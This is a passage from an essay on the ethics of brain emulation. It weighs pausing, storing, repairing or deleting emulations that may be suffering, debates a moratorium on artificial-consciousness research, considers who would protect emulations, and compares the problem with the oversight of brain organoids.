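Continuing the run is the only option that sacrifices nothing if the emulation feels nothing, so builders will be tempted to choose it. If the emulation is suffering, the harm depends partly on its speed. Ars Technica mentions that software brains might run a million times faster than human ones. At that speed, an operator who took one minute to react would leave the emulation in distress for nearly two years of its own time. Early emulations might run much more slowly, but a fast one would need software to pause it automatically.

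Keeping every early run short and studying the recordings before starting the next would be safer than pausing only after a positive test. In the earlier worked example with a 23% false-positive rate, pausing only after a positive test would interrupt 245 of 1,000 runs, 207 of them unnecessarily, and leave 62 of the 100 aware emulations running.

#### Why pausing is unlike anything in medicine

A paused emulation computes nothing. If its experiences depend on its activity, it has none while it is paused, and it could resume a century later from exactly the same state. The closest medical equivalent is anaesthesia, but an anaesthetised patient still breathes, ages and needs constant care, and may turn out to be awake.

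Pausing the emulation is a very good first response to an ambiguous result. In medicine, urgency justifies acting on weak evidence, because a patient may be in pain while the doctor waits for a better test. Waiting is much less urgent for a builder who has paused the emulation, because it is not in pain in the meantime.

Pausing an emulation is a poor final response to possible distress. An emulation paused in agony will be in agony when it restarts, so someone still has to decide whether to repair it, who should pay, and what to do if repair fails. If nobody ever restarts it, its experience has ended as completely as if they had deleted it, although somebody could still restart it while it is stored. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad partly because it ends experience and identity irreversibly, which is a reason to prefer storage to deletion. But a company could use storage to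 put off an expensive decision until it went out of business. A fixed date for reviewing each stored emulation would make that harder.

#### Repair and deletion

Builders could repair an emulation by correcting its saved state, much as a doctor treats a patient, or they could build a better version from the original scan. The second method might produce a healthy emulation without helping the damaged one, which would still be in storage. Live Science reports that it is uncertain whether storing a damaged emulation while trying to make a better one would be acceptable.

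Relatives usually make decisions for an unresponsive patient based on what the patient said earlier or would have wanted. Before a brain scan, a person could leave similar instructions about when to pause, repair or delete a faulty emulation. Chomanski similarly suggests that people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the procedure, if the emulation would be the same person. If it would be someone new, the instructions would be one person's decision about another's life, but that would still be better than leaving everything to the company.

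Deletion may matter less if there is a recent backup. Sandberg says an emulation that dies and is restored without its latest memories has suffered only a partial death. On this view, an emulation deleted after a ten-minute test run and restarted from its first saved state would lose ten minutes of memory. A backup does not reduce the concern about any pain the emulation felt during the run.

### Whether to build them at all

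None of these options is attractive if the emulation is aware and badly damaged, which is a reason not to create it. *Artificial suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. Researchers would gradually replace the ban with more precise rules as they learned more.

According to Gizmodo, he made a related argument in 2003. He imagined scientists asking for money to engineer infants with mental disabilities and study their development. Any ethics committee should refuse. Yet he argued that the first conscious machines could have similar deficits and suffer from them, with nobody on the committee to represent them. The argument applies especially well to brain emulation, because builders would find their mistakes by running defective versions.

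Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from averages of thousands of people's brain scans. At first her processing is so incoherent that she can hardly be said to believe or want anything, and it is unclear whether she is conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis. She becomes coherent after another million or so years of trial and error. The story shows how ordinary debugging could create an enormous amount of disordered experience without anyone intending harm, though it is not a forecast. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems.

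*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) makes one of several objections to a ban. It calls Metzinger's proposal unsound as it stands and says it rests on a category error, the mistake of treating one kind of thing as another. There would be nothing to ban if software were the wrong kind of thing to suffer, but functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether it is. Since the ban is meant for people who are unsure, it can't be refuted by assuming one answer.

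Chomanski makes a more practical objection, that a ban would give up whatever good emulations might do and could push the work towards unscrupulous people operating in secret. The scope of "knowingly risks" is also unclear. Eon's founders said they took seriously the possibility that their simulated fly had experiences, so a strict reading might forbid even that simulation.

The case for delay is much stronger for human emulations than for fly emulations. A damaged human emulation could feel far more kinds of distress, and its makers might owe it care indefinitely. Meanwhile, work on small animals could improve the methods for finding faults. But that work would not show whether software can feel, so a ban that lasted until someone proved the answer might never end.

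### Who would protect an emulation

Chomanski thinks the main problem is the power that others hold over an emulation. It depends on whoever controls its hardware for its survival, surroundings and memories, as a small child depends on its parents, but this dependence might last for its whole existence.

Chomanski tests whether creating such a being is wrong by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child will carry a device that lets Balthasar, the man receiving the offer, alter its mind or kill it at any time. It is permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. Chomanski concludes that the answer depends on what people are likely to do with the power, and therefore on the institutions that restrain them.

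The people in those institutions, such as inspectors, can be careless or self-interested too, and Chomanski finds little solid evidence that research ethics committees protect the people they are meant to protect. The proposed alternative is competition among protectors, in which emulations that could earn money would pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose which country to belong to, and could leave any protector that treated them badly.

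A silent, malfunctioning emulation could do none of this. Chomanski recognises this problem for emulated animals and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse but, as Chomanski admits, they would also profit from it.

The larger gap is that Chomanski's argument assumes we could know whether an emulation suffers. In a test run we might well be unable to, and a lawsuit would then fail for lack of proof. Legislators could partly avoid this problem by penalising builders who skip specified precautions, such as keeping recordings or pausing after a warning sign, because nobody would then have to prove that the emulation had suffered.

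### The cost of protecting something that feels nothing

If software cannot feel, money spent on caring for emulations is wasted, and human patients might have needed it. The assumption that emulations feel as much as real animals could also block useful research. One hope is that emulated animals could replace living ones in experiments, but this achieves much less if researchers have to treat an emulated mouse exactly like a real one.

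Virtual painkillers would preserve part of that benefit. Researchers could study movement or memory in an emulated mouse without a pain system. They could not test a painkiller on the same mouse because, as MercatorNet observes, an emulation used for such tests is useful only if it can suffer.

Michael Cook, the editor of MercatorNet, argues that if concern for any creature that can suffer leads to enforceable rights for software, the reasoning behind animal rights must be flawed. This will persuade only people who already find rights for software absurd. Someone who thinks an accurate emulation of a dog might feel pain has no reason to stop caring about the suffering of real dogs.

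The worry about cost is more serious, but it applies to some measures much more than others. Short runs and automatic pauses would be cheap, while running thousands of damaged emulations indefinitely in pleasant virtual surroundings could be extremely expensive. Under Birch's proportionality test, a small chance of suffering could justify the cheap measures without justifying the expensive one.

### Brain organoids

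Scientists already face a version of this problem with neural organoids, small pieces of living human brain tissue grown from stem cells. In November 2025, researchers, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to oversee the work. The conference's 2026 paper, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, summarises what they decided.

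Organoids can now contain one to two million neurons, roughly as many as a bee's brain. The report considers current ones unlikely to be sentient, because they lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers think consciousness requires in mammals. They also have no senses unless scientists transplant them into an animal. But the report acknowledges that there is no definitive marker of sentience to check for.

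It mainly proposes a two-to-three-year process, led by a small team with money from several funders, and recommends neither a moratorium nor binding rules. The process would produce draft guidelines, a system for monitoring the field, material for the public, a broader network of participants and a plan for a permanent organisation. The guidelines would cover the welfare of animals that receive transplants, consent from cell donors, dangerous uses, communication and medical treatments.

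That list omits suffering in the organoids themselves. The report proposes that monitors look for warning signs, such as sustained rhythmic activity or complexity approaching that of a simple sentient animal. It leaves the thresholds to academic discussion and says that work on the guidelines should not normally wait for them to be settled. Some participants also wanted certain combinations of size, complexity and function to trigger a compulsory ethics review. The main international guidelines for stem cell research currently require scientists only to report work on organoids in a dish.

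The report argues that uncertainty makes early prohibition unjustified, but also that nobody can be confident worrying capacities will never appear. This is reasonable for organoids, which are gradually becoming more complex, so monitors have some chance of noticing a change before it matters. Human emulation would give them less warning, because the first full test run would have about as many neurons as a person and would pass any size threshold as soon as it started. Any compulsory review would have to happen before that run.

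Emulations should be easier to keep track of than organoids. One working group at Asilomar complained that nobody knows how much organoid research is going on, because no central record exists. Emulation software could log every run automatically, including how long it lasted, what faults it had and whether anyone saved its final state.
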